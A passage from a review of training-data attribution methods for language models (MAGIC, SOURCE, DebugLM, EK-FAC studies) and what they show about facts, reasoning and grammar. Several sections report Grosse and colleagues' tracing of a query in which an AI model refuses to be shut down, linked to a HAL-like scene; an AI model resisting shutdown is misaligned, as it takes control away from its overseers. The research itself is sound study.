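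In directions of high curvature, this factor is close to 1/σ, the same as the inverse Hessian. In directions of low curvature, it levels off at ηK, because the parameters can move only a limited distance in K steps. For 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, a direction with curvature 10 gets a factor of 0.1, the same as the inverse Hessian would give. A direction with curvature 0.1 gets 6.3, where the inverse Hessian would give 10.

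The damped formula behaves in much the same way if λ is set to 1/(ηK), so damping can be interpreted as reflecting how long training lasted. SOURCE with a single segment is approximately the ordinary influence function. With several segments, it can also trace a document's effect from an early stage of training through a later stage on different data, by multiplying the document's effect by exp(−ηKσ) for each later segment.

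Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC for the curvature at each checkpoint, so the computation SOURCE needs grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints. They used six checkpoints, which took six times as much computation as an ordinary influence calculation, on models with up to 120 million parameters.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, went back to the exact calculation. MAGIC starts at the end of training with the gradient of the query's loss, Δ, and works backwards. For plain gradient descent, it does two things at each step:

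- For every document in that step's batch, it adds −η∇L(z, θ) · Δ to the document's score.
- It replaces Δ with (I − ηH)Δ, which is the sensitivity of the query's loss to the parameters one step earlier.

When the calculation reaches the first step, every document has a score for how the query's loss would change if that document were given more weight. The same procedure works for optimizers that keep running averages, as long as the program treats those averages as part of the model's state.

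The backward pass needs the intermediate models in reverse order, and an algorithm called REPLAY supplies them without storing them all. It saves a few checkpoints and, when it needs the model from a step in between, trains forward again from the nearest earlier one, according to *GUILD* (2026), a robotics paper that uses MAGIC to select training data. This only works if training is exactly repeatable, with the same data order and the same random choices. According to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced REPLAY, both the storage and the number of repeated runs grow with the logarithm of the number of steps.

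With the random choices fixed, the score predicts how this particular training run would have turned out with different data, whereas the leave-one-out effect averages over many runs. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the predictions nearly matched the results of retraining when they removed 1% of the data. They tested this on a small image classifier and on fine-tuning two language models, the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 and the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2B (through small added matrices), but not on a full pretraining run.

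MAGIC requires a lot of compute to trace a large model's abilities, because each backward pass scores every document for only one query and takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Chang and colleagues' 5,415 queries would take as much compute as 16,000 to 27,000 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) presents a method meant to recover the scores for many queries together.

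The second weakness is that training has to be smooth, meaning a small change in a document's weight must not produce wildly different effects. Ordinary training often isn't smooth, but Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps before the traced period begins fixes this. Documents from those early steps then get no score.

The calculation can fail on longer training runs. When Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to the full training of a model with 86 million parameters, the numbers overflowed. Limiting their size let the calculation finish, but the scores were then hardly better than chance. The overflow probably happened because the factor I − ηH exceeds one wherever the loss curves downwards. A factor of 1.01 applied 10,000 times gives more than 10⁴³, which is too large for a standard 32-bit number. MAGIC did work over the 100-step stretches described earlier, in a model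 with 152 million parameters.

### Scoring documents without their gradients

Several newer methods avoid computing document gradients. The Bayesian influence functions of Kreer and colleagues use only the loss on each document, which a forward pass through the model gives. They calculate the scores from how these losses vary under the random noise described in the last section.

This method needs no preparation, whereas EK-FAC must first decompose matrices, which takes compute that grows with the cube of a layer's width. It also scores every pair of tokens in the documents and queries at once, where EK-FAC would need a separate pass for each token. In Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, the strongest links included "She" with the French "elle", and "3" with "three". EK-FAC takes less compute when there are many queries and whole documents are scored, because its preparation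 is spread across them. In slides from 2026, Kreer and colleagues give the method's current limits as about three billion parameters and 50 million tokens.

Berdoz and colleagues reverse the calculation. Starting from the finished model, they take ten training steps to lower the loss on the query's text and, separately, ten steps to raise it. They then compute the loss on every training document under both altered models and rank the documents by the absolute difference. They reason that if training on a document affects the query, training on the query should affect the document. The influence formula supports this for small changes, since swapping the document and the query leaves it the same. However, every query needs two forward passes over the whole corpus, and ranking by absolute difference does not separate documents that help from documents that harm.

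*STRIDE* (2026) changes a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between layers, and works out document scores from the effects of perturbing subsets of the data. The computation it needs grows slowly enough for experiments on OLMo 2-7B and a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, though these were qualitative and showed examples of what the method finds. According to the paper, the method's main assumption, that the influences of documents add up, may fail for strongly memorised text. The paper leaves reinforcement learning to future work.

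### Training a model to name its sources

*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records the connection between training data and a model's output during training, whereas all the methods so far try to reconstruct it afterwards. It gives each dataset its own tag, a special token added to the model's vocabulary, and trains the model on every example in two forms. One is the ordinary question and answer. The other begins with a debug token and ends with the tag of the example's dataset. After training, a developer who puts the debug token before a prompt gets an answer followed by a tag, while ordinary users see no difference.

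Mo and colleagues tested this on two models with eight billion parameters, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B, using four datasets for instruction tuning and a fifth for reinforcement learning. On held-out questions, the models gave the right tag about 96% of the time. When the single tag for a dataset about invented authors was replaced with 199 tags, one per author, the models still outperformed text-matching methods. Mo and colleagues also trained the models to refuse questions related to any dataset whose tag the developer adds to the prompt. This worked almost every time and rarely affected questions from the other datasets.

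The tag is a learned guess about which dataset an answer belongs to, and the training does not tie that guess to what would happen if the dataset were removed. A separate one-billion-parameter classifier that read only the answers named the right dataset slightly more often, about 98% of the time. The five datasets covered quite different subjects, including medical advice and hazardous knowledge, so recognising the topic could be enough. When Mo and colleagues turned some questions into multiple choice, so that the answer was a single letter, the tags remained accurate while outside methods failed. However, the model could still have recognised the topic from the question.

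DebugLM also identifies datasets rather than individual documents, and developers cannot add it to a model after training. Mo and colleagues leave open whether it could work with the millions of overlapping sources in a web corpus.

### How much text researchers have searched

The main studies make different compromises between the size of the model, the amount of text and the number of queries:

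| Study | Model | Text searched | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | up to 52 billion parameters | at least 5 billion tokens, a fraction of the corpus | fewer than 100 |
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | the whole corpus, 160 billion tokens | 5,415 factual prompts and about 6,900 others |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | GPT-2, 125 million parameters | all of the fine-tuning text | 50 |
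| Berdoz and colleagues | a small model of the GPT-2 type | the whole corpus, 230 million tokens | 25 |

Chang and colleagues could cover a whole corpus partly because theirs was small by current standards. It had 160 billion tokens, equal to about 3.5% of the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct and about 1% of FineWeb. The sample that Grosse and colleagues scanned would equal about 0.03% of FineWeb, and the 50 million tokens that Kreer and colleagues give as their limit would equal about 0.0003%.

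Storing the gradients for a much larger search would be feasible, but computing them would be harder. If its passages were the same length as Chang and colleagues', FineWeb would contain about 34 billion, and their projected gradients would take up about 4.5 petabytes at two bytes per number. Computing those gradients for a model with eight billion parameters would take about 94 times as much work as Chang and colleagues' index, and larger models would take more. Larger models may also need longer vectors, since 65,536 numbers were already too few for the best results at eight billion parameters.

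## Is influence concentrated in a few documents or spread over many?

The main evidence comes from Grosse and colleagues, and Anthropic summed up their answer as "in between". A small share of the training documents accounts for much of the influence on a model's answer, but that share still contains many thousands of documents, and each one contributes very little.

Grosse and colleagues compared four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Most of the results come from the scan described earlier, which covered at least ten million 512-token passages. Their queries included simple facts, mathematics, programming, translation and role-play. Many of the replies they traced came from an AI assistant built on a model larger than any of the four. The scores describe smaller models before any fine-tuning, so they can help explain how such a reply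 became possible, but not why the assistant gave it instead of another.

### The top scores follow a power law

To see how quickly the scores fall off, Grosse and colleagues scanned about five million passages with the largest model and fitted curves to the 500 highest scores for each of eight queries. A power law gave the best fit for most of them. Under a power law, the number of passages scoring above x is proportional to

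x^−(α − 1)

where α differs from query to query. (The paper prints the exponent as −α, but its statements about the variance hold only for −(α − 1).) For a query in which the assistant refuses to be shut down, α is 2.28. Doubling the score then leaves 41% as many passages, and multiplying it by ten leaves about 5%. A bell curve falls off far faster. Of the values more than three standard deviations above its mean, fewer than one in a million are also more than six above it.

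The power law only roughly describes how influence is spread over documents. A statistical test ruled it out for two of the eight queries, including one about what water is made of. Ruis and colleagues also found power laws when they scored five million documents for their influence on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

In the 22-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1% of passages carried between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Ruis and colleagues found less concentration, with about 20% of positive influence in the top 5% of documents. Grosse and colleagues call their calculation very crude because it leaves out negative scores. Many of the small positive scores may be noise that the negative ones would cancel. If so, the total is too large and the share of the top 1% too small, so they suspect influence is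 more concentrated than they calculated.

### Even the highest scores are small

A score of 1 means that one extra copy of the passage would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by e, or about 2.7. A score of 0.1 means the probability would be multiplied by about 1.1. For the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted, scores above 0.1 were rare and no passage reached 1.

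That is very little compared with what a model has to learn to produce a typical reply. Suppose a reply has 60 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of one in four. The log-probability of the whole reply is −83. A model that had learned nothing relevant might give each token a probability of one in 20, for a total of −180. Making up the difference would take nearly 1,000 passages with a score of 0.1 each. This calculation is only an illustration, since the scores of individual passages do not add up reliably for large groups, but it shows why one passage, or ten, could not account for the reply.

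The power law is consistent with this, because 1% of a large corpus is still a lot of text. In a scan of five million passages, 1% is 50,000 passages.

Grosse and colleagues published the scores of the six highest-scoring passages for seven queries. For all seven, the top score was lower in their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, than in the one with 810 million, by a factor of 3 to 26. Influence may spread over more documents as models grow, or the larger model may already predict the completions well, which makes every gradient smaller. The pattern may not be general, since Ruis and colleagues found higher scores in their 35-billion-parameter model than in their smaller one after dividing each score by the amount of information in the completion.

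When even the highest-scoring training passage has a low influence score, the result is consistent with the model having learned from many different texts or from many copies of the same text. To check that their method could detect copying, Grosse and colleagues traced six famous passages that the model could complete from memory. In each case, the top-scoring training passages contained the exact words. The best match scored 0.452 for a part of the Gettysburg Address but just 0.009 for the first line of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, although the model had memorised that line too. This is probably because the corpus contains many copies of the line and the finished model already predicts it well, so one more copy would make little difference.

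The search covered only part of the training text, which is another reason for caution. If the power law for the shutdown query held beyond the sample, searching 100 times as much text would typically raise the highest score about 36-fold. The unsearched text could then contain passages that score above 1. These would probably not be near-copies of the answer, because the word filter described earlier is good at finding those. Grosse and colleagues used the filter to look for copied sentences in many of the assistant's ordinary replies and found no clear case.

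A complete search of the pretraining data would settle this question, but few have been done. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) reports only one study that had scored an entire pretraining corpus, by Chang and colleagues. Their scores do not measure the size of each document's effect, so they cannot show how much of an answer the top documents explain.

### Influential passages are more abstract in larger models

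The content of the top passages gives a better indication of what a model learned from them. Grosse and colleagues found that in the smallest model these passages often shared only a word or phrase with the query. In the largest model they usually shared its subject or method:

| Query | A top passage, 810 million parameters | A top passage, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant refuses to be shut down | A report on an Israeli coalition government that includes the words "continue existing" | A scene in a novel where a lonely computer named Hal pleads with a spacecraft's crew to stay |
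| A word problem about selling clips to friends | A court case about the clips that should have held up a lift | A worked trigonometry problem |
| Code for a binary search, with variables renamed A, B, C and so on | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | A binary search in another programming language, with ordinary variable names |
| A joke answer naming Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | A post about a song by Nickelback, a band the answer mentions | A satire about Brexit |

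The binary-search query is a stricter test than the others because its variables are renamed. With names such as "left", "right" and "mid", a passage could have matched on vocabulary alone. Without them, the query and the Java code share mostly the structure of the algorithm.

For the shutdown query, the 20 highest-scoring passages in the smallest model all shared short strings of tokens with the reply but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. In the largest model, the second-ranked passage was about a man dying of thirst in a desert who meets a snake. It doesn't involve AI, so its influence suggests that the model had linked a human's wish to survive with a machine's.

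Grosse and colleagues take these results as evidence that the assistant was imitating characters and descriptions in its training data, at a fairly abstract level. If the refusal had come from planning, they would have expected some of the top-scoring passages to be about complex plans, but none were. They consider this weak evidence against planning. A model could learn to plan from so many documents that none of them would stand out, so a list of top passages can't rule planning out.

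Model size made less difference for simple facts. For the query "inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", the top passages often contained the answer even in the smallest model. For the query "George Washington was the first US president", the largest model's list looks worse than the smallest model's. The crowdworkers found that only two of the largest model's six highest-scoring passages stated the fact. The highest-scoring passage was about the television series *Doctor Who*, and its only visible link to the query was the word "first".

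In a more controlled test, Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for each of the shutdown and water queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and scored the same passages again. In the smallest model, the passages had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence grew with each increase in model size. Because only the language of the query changes, this test depends less on anyone's judgement of what counts as abstract, though it covers just two queries.

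### Where the influence sits in the network

EK-FAC handles each layer separately, so a score can be split into one contribution per layer. Grosse and colleagues added up these contributions over 25,000 scores, the top 500 for each of 50 queries, and found that influence was spread almost evenly from the lowest layers to the highest.

The distribution of influence across layers differed a great deal between queries. For famous quotations and simple facts, most of the influence was in the upper layers, which are closest to the output. For mathematics, programming and translation, it was mainly in the middle layers. For role-play, it was also mostly in the middle layers, with some in the upper and lower layers.

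When Grosse and colleagues recalculated the scores using only one third of the layers at a time, the middle third gave the most abstract matches. For the inflation query, the top passage from the upper layers was about the Consumer Price Index in India. The top passage from the middle layers discussed consumer confidence, trade deficits and household spending, without mentioning the index. Earlier studies often scored only the final layer to save computation, and this result suggests they would have missed the more abstract kinds of influence.

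In the smallest model, the pattern was similar for quotations and role-play but unclear for mathematics and code, which it handled less well.

### Word order matters even in the largest model

Grosse and colleagues noticed that passages influencing the answer "George Washington" nearly always mentioned the first president before giving the name. They tested this with an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. They wrote various training passages about him and calculated how much each would influence the completion "Zorald Pfaff".

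Rewording the fact made little difference to its influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", the influence dropped sharply. Deleting everything about the presidency did not change the remaining influence, so it came from the name alone. As far as the influence scores show, the name-first sentence did nothing to teach the model who the president was.

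Translation showed the same effect. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, most of the top 100 passages had English text followed by Mandarin. In one example, reversing the order of the two languages lowered the influence score from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model processes the words it has already read from the lowest layers upwards, but works out the details of the next word in the highest layers. Learning to process a name when reading it may not change how the model predicts that name. They add that real training might carry knowledge across the two orders in ways that influence scores don't capture.

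The finding is some evidence against the idea that larger models simply learn the content of a text. A sentence that states the right fact in the wrong order has almost no influence on a reply, even though a passage about a man in a desert can influence a reply about shutting down a computer.

### How secure is the link between size and abstraction?

Much of the evidence for the trend consists of examples that Grosse and colleagues chose, and they did not always show the top-ranked passage. For the largest model, they showed the binary search in Java, which ranked third, and say they chose it to highlight an interesting case. The two passages ranked above it, Python code with if-else statements and a Java sorting algorithm, were more loosely related to the query.

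Some passages got nearly all of their score from one or two tokens and seemed unrelated to the query, so Grosse and colleagues also filtered the results by how concentrated each passage's score was. They divided the L² norm of the token scores (the square root of the sum of their squares) by the L¹ norm (the sum of their absolute values). This ratio is 1 if a single token carries the whole score and 1/√n if n tokens share it equally. They treated a passage as spurious if its ratio was above two thirds, which corresponds to one or two of the 512 tokens sharing the whole score equally.

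The rule was the same for every model, but it favours passages that match the query throughout over those that match at a single word. It is unknown whether the discarded passages reflect errors in the calculation or real influence.

The crowdworkers' lists include the passages that the filter would remove, and they show how noisy the scores can be. For a word problem about babysitting wages, the smallest model's top passage was about a German politician and scored 9.9. Taken literally, that score means one more copy of the passage would make the correct solution about 20,000 times as likely. Most of the other five passages in the top six were computer code with no apparent connection to the problem. In the largest model, most of the top six involved calculations or word problems. Some of the apparent growth in abstraction could therefore come from the estimates becoming less noisy in larger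 models, or from small models failing at the task. If a model lacks an ability, there may be no sensible source to find for it.

Later work indirectly supports the trend. Ruis and colleagues looked for the answers to factual questions in the 500 most influential documents. They found them for 55% of the questions with their seven-billion-parameter model and for 30% with the larger one. This is consistent with larger models depending less on texts that state the answer. However, only 16 of the 40 questions were the same for both models, and Ruis and colleagues also used EK-FAC, so any bias in that method would affect both studies.

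Kreer and colleagues' method, which needs no Hessian and can include the attention layers, avoids that bias. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, they found links between related words such as "objectives", "goals" and "motives". Links based on meaning are therefore not just a product of EK-FAC, but results from one model cannot show whether such links grow with model size.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens and traced several grammatical patterns to the training text. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", the most influential training passages more often contained a reflexive when the model had been trained on less text. With more training text, a larger share of these passages contained related structures such as "the boy hurt his knee". They connect this with the trend that Grosse and colleagues reported, but the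 results for the other patterns changed only modestly. They also used a larger network for the biggest amounts of text and trained each model only once, so the effect of model size alone is hard to isolate.

The main apparent counterevidence is *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), whose subtitle states that data influences models consistently across scale. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar in a model with 67 million parameters, cites both results. It argues that its method may remain valid for larger models because training data tends to affect small and large models in correlated ways. It also expects the words and structures of the influential sentences to change with model size, as Grosse and colleagues found.

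The correlation between a small and a large model's influence scores across a whole corpus depends mostly on ordinary documents, so it can stay high even if the two models' most influential documents are completely different. A small model could therefore help identify which datasets matter for a large one, even if it is a poor guide to the large model's most influential documents.

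## Do facts, reasoning skills and grammar come from different kinds of text?

Researchers have traced facts, reasoning and grammar separately, and the text that influences the model differs between them. One way to compare the results is by how much of that text is direct or indirect evidence. Direct evidence states the fact or shows the skill, while indirect evidence helps the model learn it without stating or showing it. For example, the sentence "Brussels is the capital of Belgium" is direct evidence for that fact, and a report on a trade fair in Brussels that mentions Belgian exhibitors is indirect evidence.

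### Reasoning questions share their sources

Ruis and colleagues compared reasoning and facts in the same two models, from Cohere's Command R series, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They drew their five million passages from every stage of pretraining and scored them for 40 reasoning questions and 40 factual ones per model. Each model got every type of reasoning question in its set right at least 80% of the time. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger also solved linear equations. Each query included the model's written working as well as its final answer.

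Ruis and colleagues tested whether the model was looking up remembered answers or using a method it had learned. For each pair of questions, they calculated the correlation between the two sets of influence scores across all five million passages. A model using a learned method would draw on the same documents for every slope question, while one looking up answers would need different documents for each, because the numbers differ.

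For slope questions in the smaller model, the correlation averaged 0.32. To check that similar wording was not the cause, they also wrote questions that look like reasoning but need none. One states that the slope of a line is −22 and then asks for the slope. Its scores had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those of the real slope questions. For each type of question, they then counted the pairs with a higher correlation than any question of that type had with a question of another kind:

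| Questions | Model | Pairs above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion parameters | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7 billion parameters | 120 of 190 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7 billion parameters | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion parameters | 34 of 190 |
| Facts | 7 billion parameters | 5 of 780 |
| Facts | 35 billion parameters | 0 of 780 |

The result does not hold for every kind of reasoning. Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial similarity explains most of the correlation between questions about linear equations, which the larger model could solve reliably only when the answer was positive. Even for slopes, where the correlation is 0.32, two questions share only about a tenth of the variation in their document scores. The rest depends on the particular question or is noise.

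Many of the shared documents show how to do the calculation. Passages that work out a slope in code or in mathematical notation appeared among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. They include a JavaScript function for the equation of a line and a multiple-choice question whose correct option is the formula (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁). There were only 20 different such passages, so the same ones came up repeatedly.

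The answers themselves were much rarer. Ruis and colleagues searched the top 500 passages for each question, using keywords and a larger language model, and checked the results by hand. As reported earlier, they found answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. They found answers to only two reasoning questions for the smaller model (they give this as 7.4%, although two of 40 is 5%) and none for the larger one. For both of those questions, the steps of the answer came from separate passages.

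Some of the missing answers were in the sample but had little influence. One passage contained 5 + 4 = 9, the first step of (5 + 4) × 2, but ranked 2,140th for that question. In a wider search for the smaller model, 9 of the 43 passages that gave the result of a reasoning step ranked in the top 0.02%, compared with 35 of the 73 that answered a factual question. The counts for the larger model, 4 of 7 and 15 of 17, are too small to establish a difference.

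The top passage for a question about the world's tallest mountain was a trivia list that gives the height of Everest. This list ranked in the top ten for 4 of the 40 factual questions, whereas a worksheet on the order of operations did so for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

Whether reasoning comes from direct or indirect evidence depends on what one is tracing. A worked slope calculation is indirect evidence for the answer to a question with different numbers, but it is direct evidence for the ability to calculate slopes, because it shows the skill. The source of that ability is a collection of demonstrations, none of which needs to contain the numbers in the question.

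### How much each document matters, and the role of code

Ruis and colleagues also found that individual documents usually influenced reasoning less than facts, comparing documents at the same rank after dividing each score by the amount of information in the completion. Their influence also varied less from one reasoning question to another than between factual questions. The difference between reasoning and facts was larger in the 35-billion-parameter model. A factual question may depend on a few specific documents that the sample may or may not include, which would explain why the scores for facts vary more.

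However, influence on reasoning was more concentrated in the larger model, where the top passages carried a bigger share of the total positive influence for reasoning than for facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest this may be because a model has to see a fact many times before it remembers it. They also warn that the difference could be noise, because the top passage for the reasoning question with the most concentrated scores was unrelated to the question.

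The top passages for facts and for reasoning also came from different parts of the corpus. For reasoning, the top 50 passages contained 50 to 62 times as much text from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming, as a random sample. Other code was about twice as common as expected. For facts, the most over-represented sources were a collection of maths and trivia (16 to 27 times) and Wikipedia (5 to 6 times).

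Code was over-represented among the passages with the most negative scores, which the calculation identifies as harmful, as well as among those with the most positive scores. It was also over-represented for the look-alike questions that required no reasoning. Code therefore seems to strongly affect how these models write out mathematical answers, in both directions. The rankings alone do not show that adding more code would improve the models' reasoning, though the finding is often taken to mean that code teaches models to reason.

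The models might instead depend on rare documents that the sample missed, since it held 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining data. In that case, every document in the sample would appear to have little influence. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the top passages are clearly relevant and the models should not need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. Another limitation is that they did not score fine-tuning data, although fine-tuned versions of the models wrote the answers.

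### Hard maths and easy code

In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) traced reasoning to fine-tuning data instead. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on about 17,000 problems with long solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They then used EK-FAC to estimate how each example influenced the log-probability of correct answers to other problems.

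Maths and code examples each helped with the other subject. Hard maths problems had higher influence scores than easy ones for both subjects, but among code examples, the easy ones helped most with coding. Kou and colleagues suggest that simple programs teach structure and syntax more clearly, while the maths examples already supply the logic.

They tested this by changing the mixture and training again. One new dataset replaced easy maths problems with hard ones and hard coding problems with easy ones. Another did the opposite. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems and LiveCodeBench tests programming:

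| Model and training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, original mixture | 10.0% | 6.7% | 77.2% | 33.8% |
| 7 billion, harder maths and easier code | 20.0% | 16.7% | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| 7 billion, easier maths and harder code | 13.0% | 10.0% | 76.4% | 30.0% |
| 14 billion, original mixture | 20.0% | 13.3% | 84.4% | 45.3% |
| 14 billion, harder maths and easier code | 23.0% | 23.3% | 84.4% | 45.5% |
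| 14 billion, easier maths and harder code | 20.0% | 23.3% | 83.0% | 43.8% |

The coding results agree with the influence scores, although the gain was small for the 7-billion-parameter model and almost zero for the larger one. The competition results are harder to interpret. Kou and colleagues emphasise that the recommended mixture doubled the smaller model's AIME 2024 score, but the opposite mixture also raised three of the four AIME scores and left the other unchanged. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the doubling means three more correct answers.

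Kou and colleagues also deleted one sentence at a time from the examples and recalculated each example's score. Many of the solutions continue past the right answer with a search for another way to reach it. The sentences in these searches had positive influence, although other researchers had dismissed such searching as overthinking. Fine-tuning without them lowered the MATH500 score from 77.2% to 73.8%. The most influential tokens in the maths solutions were connecting words such as "However" and "Therefore", while those in the coding solutions were mostly headings and programming syntax.

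Results from fine-tuning may not carry over to pretraining. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) cites a study by Akter and colleagues in which adding reasoning examples during pretraining brought benefits that adding the same kind of data later could not fully provide.

### For facts, the text that states is often not the text that moves

BM25, the search-engine formula introduced earlier, gives a passage D the score

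Σ IDF(w) × f (k + 1) / (f + k (1 − b + b |D| / avg))

The sum runs over the words w in the query, and f is the number of times w occurs in the passage. IDF(w), the inverse document frequency, is larger for rarer words, so a surname counts for much more than "city". Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. With k set to 1.5 and a passage of average length, one occurrence multiplies IDF(w) by 1, two by 1.43 and ten by 2.17, and the factor always stays below 2.5. The last part compares the passage's length, |D|, with the average, and b sets how heavily the formula penalises long passages.

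In the comparison described earlier, BM25 was better at finding passages that state a fact, and TrackStar was better at finding passages that move the model. Chang and colleagues also tested Gecko, a neural network that represents texts as vectors and places texts with similar meanings close together. The table covers both their search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and their search of the whole pretraining corpus. The gain is the average rise in the probability of the correct answer after one more training step on a retrieved text:

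| Method | Wikipedia: fact stated in the top ten | Wikipedia: gain | Whole corpus: fact stated in the top ten | Whole corpus: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41% | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 79.4% | 0.31% | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90% | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Gecko, which matches meaning and not just words, found the facts about as often as BM25 did, but its passages influenced the model's answers even less. So the gap between stating a fact and influencing the answer is not simply due to BM25 being a crude search method.

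What was the other influential text? These examples are all top-ranked passages from the whole corpus:

| Prompt and answer | TrackStar's top passage | What might connect them |
|---|---|---|
| Disneyland is named after Walt Disney | Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw | The same relation between a place and a person |
| Lars Johansson speaks Swedish | A family record of Lars Johan Larsson, born in 1849 | Similar names |
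| Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language was Dutch | A note that he was born in Amsterdam | A plausible inference |
| Cadillac was formed in Detroit | A listing for a podcast about games and comics | Nothing apparent |

For moderately common facts, whose two names occur together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of the top-ten passages stated the fact. About another 40% matched at least part of one of the names. Overall, 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer. Chang and colleagues suggest that such passages make the model more likely to give that answer in general, much as a person might guess "English" when asked what language someone speaks.

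Passages stating the fact became less common again for facts that occurred more than 10,000 times. Part of the reason is bad data, such as a prompt asking which country a place called "City" is in. The other likely reason is the weakness of influence scores described earlier. The model learned these facts early in training, so their gradients were small by the end.

Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 answers marked wrong. For 28.5% of them, the top ten passages included one that supported the answer, often because the answer was acceptable. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the dataset's answer was "comedian". Most of the other passages matched only part of a name, which is consistent with the model guessing.

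TrackStar gave higher ranks to sentences that state the fact as models grew and trained for longer. This seems to contradict the drop from 55% to 30% between the two models that Ruis and colleagues studied. However, they describe their larger model's factual questions as much more obscure, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened. Chang and colleagues tested models of three sizes on the same facts, which makes theirs the better comparison. The trend towards more abstract influences in larger models may therefore not apply to facts.

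### Removing the advantage of shared words

*NanoKnow* (2026), a study of what language models know, says that where their factual knowledge comes from is still an open research question, and that even a keyword-search method like BM25 can be a strong baseline. BM25 depends on the relevant text using the same words as the question. Ruis and colleagues found answers to English questions in other languages, including a Portuguese news report that gives the height of Everest. A search for English words would easily miss such a passage.

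*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, reduced this advantage by changing names in the supporting texts. Replacing Microsoft with Google, for instance, gives a text that is coherent but false. Across three models, BM25 then placed 24% to 31% of the relevant texts in its top 50, while comparing the directions of gradients placed 49% to 63% there. Most of the other gradient methods also did better than BM25, but a plain dot product of gradients found only 23% in the largest model (eight billion parameters).

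In the same eight-billion-parameter model, comparing internal representations of the texts found 62.5% of the relevant ones, almost exactly as many as comparing gradient directions. Information from inside the model therefore improved the results when the words no longer matched, even if it was not an estimate of influence.

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, built a larger test from 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. They continued pretraining nine open models, with roughly one to eight billion parameters, on these articles and rewritten versions of them. They asked five short questions about each article and tried to find its text from the model's reply. They also disguised some of the questions, for example by adding irrelevant text or a role-play.

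The hardest texts to rule out were "anti-documents", versions of an article that keep its topic, names and much of its wording but omit or change the facts needed to answer the questions. A method that detects only resemblance will rank them highly.

Across all models and types of question, the best of 11 search methods put a correct source in its top ten 37.3% of the time. Combining a text search with the models' internal activations raised this to 42.3%. Li and colleagues also trained a small network to tell real sources from near misses, using examples with known sources, including anti-documents. It reached 52.2% on articles it had not trained on. Examples with known sources are easy to produce for invented articles but much harder to obtain for a real web corpus.

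Because the facts were invented, a model that knew one must have learned it from this collection. But Li and colleagues count an article and all its paraphrases as correct sources, and they did not measure which of these texts changed the model. Their rankings identify text that supports an answer, which is corroborative attribution as defined earlier. Li and colleagues describe the causal question, which text changed the model, as complementary to theirs.

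The causal sources of a fact therefore include passages about similar names and places, which may have affected the model's answer more than the passages that state the fact.

### Grammar comes mostly from sentences that do not show the construction

Grammar provides the strongest evidence that models learn from indirect text. In 2024, Patil and colleagues removed the sentences containing a given construction from a corpus and found that models could still learn it from the rest, usually with only a modest drop in performance. The study did not identify which of the remaining sentences the models learned it from.

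Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence functions to look for it. They trained five models of 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, varying only the random starting parameters. The tests were pairs of sentences such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain", of which only one is grammatical. They covered 15 constructions. For each pair, the number they traced was

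−log σ(log P(correct sentence) − log P(incorrect sentence))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result is close to zero when the model strongly prefers the correct sentence. It changes smoothly, as gradient methods require, and the pairs that the model gets wrong or only narrowly gets right affect the scores most.

Dai and colleagues scored every training sentence with EK-FAC and used hand-written rules to set aside direct evidence. They removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained each model from its original starting point. For comparison, they did the same with 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

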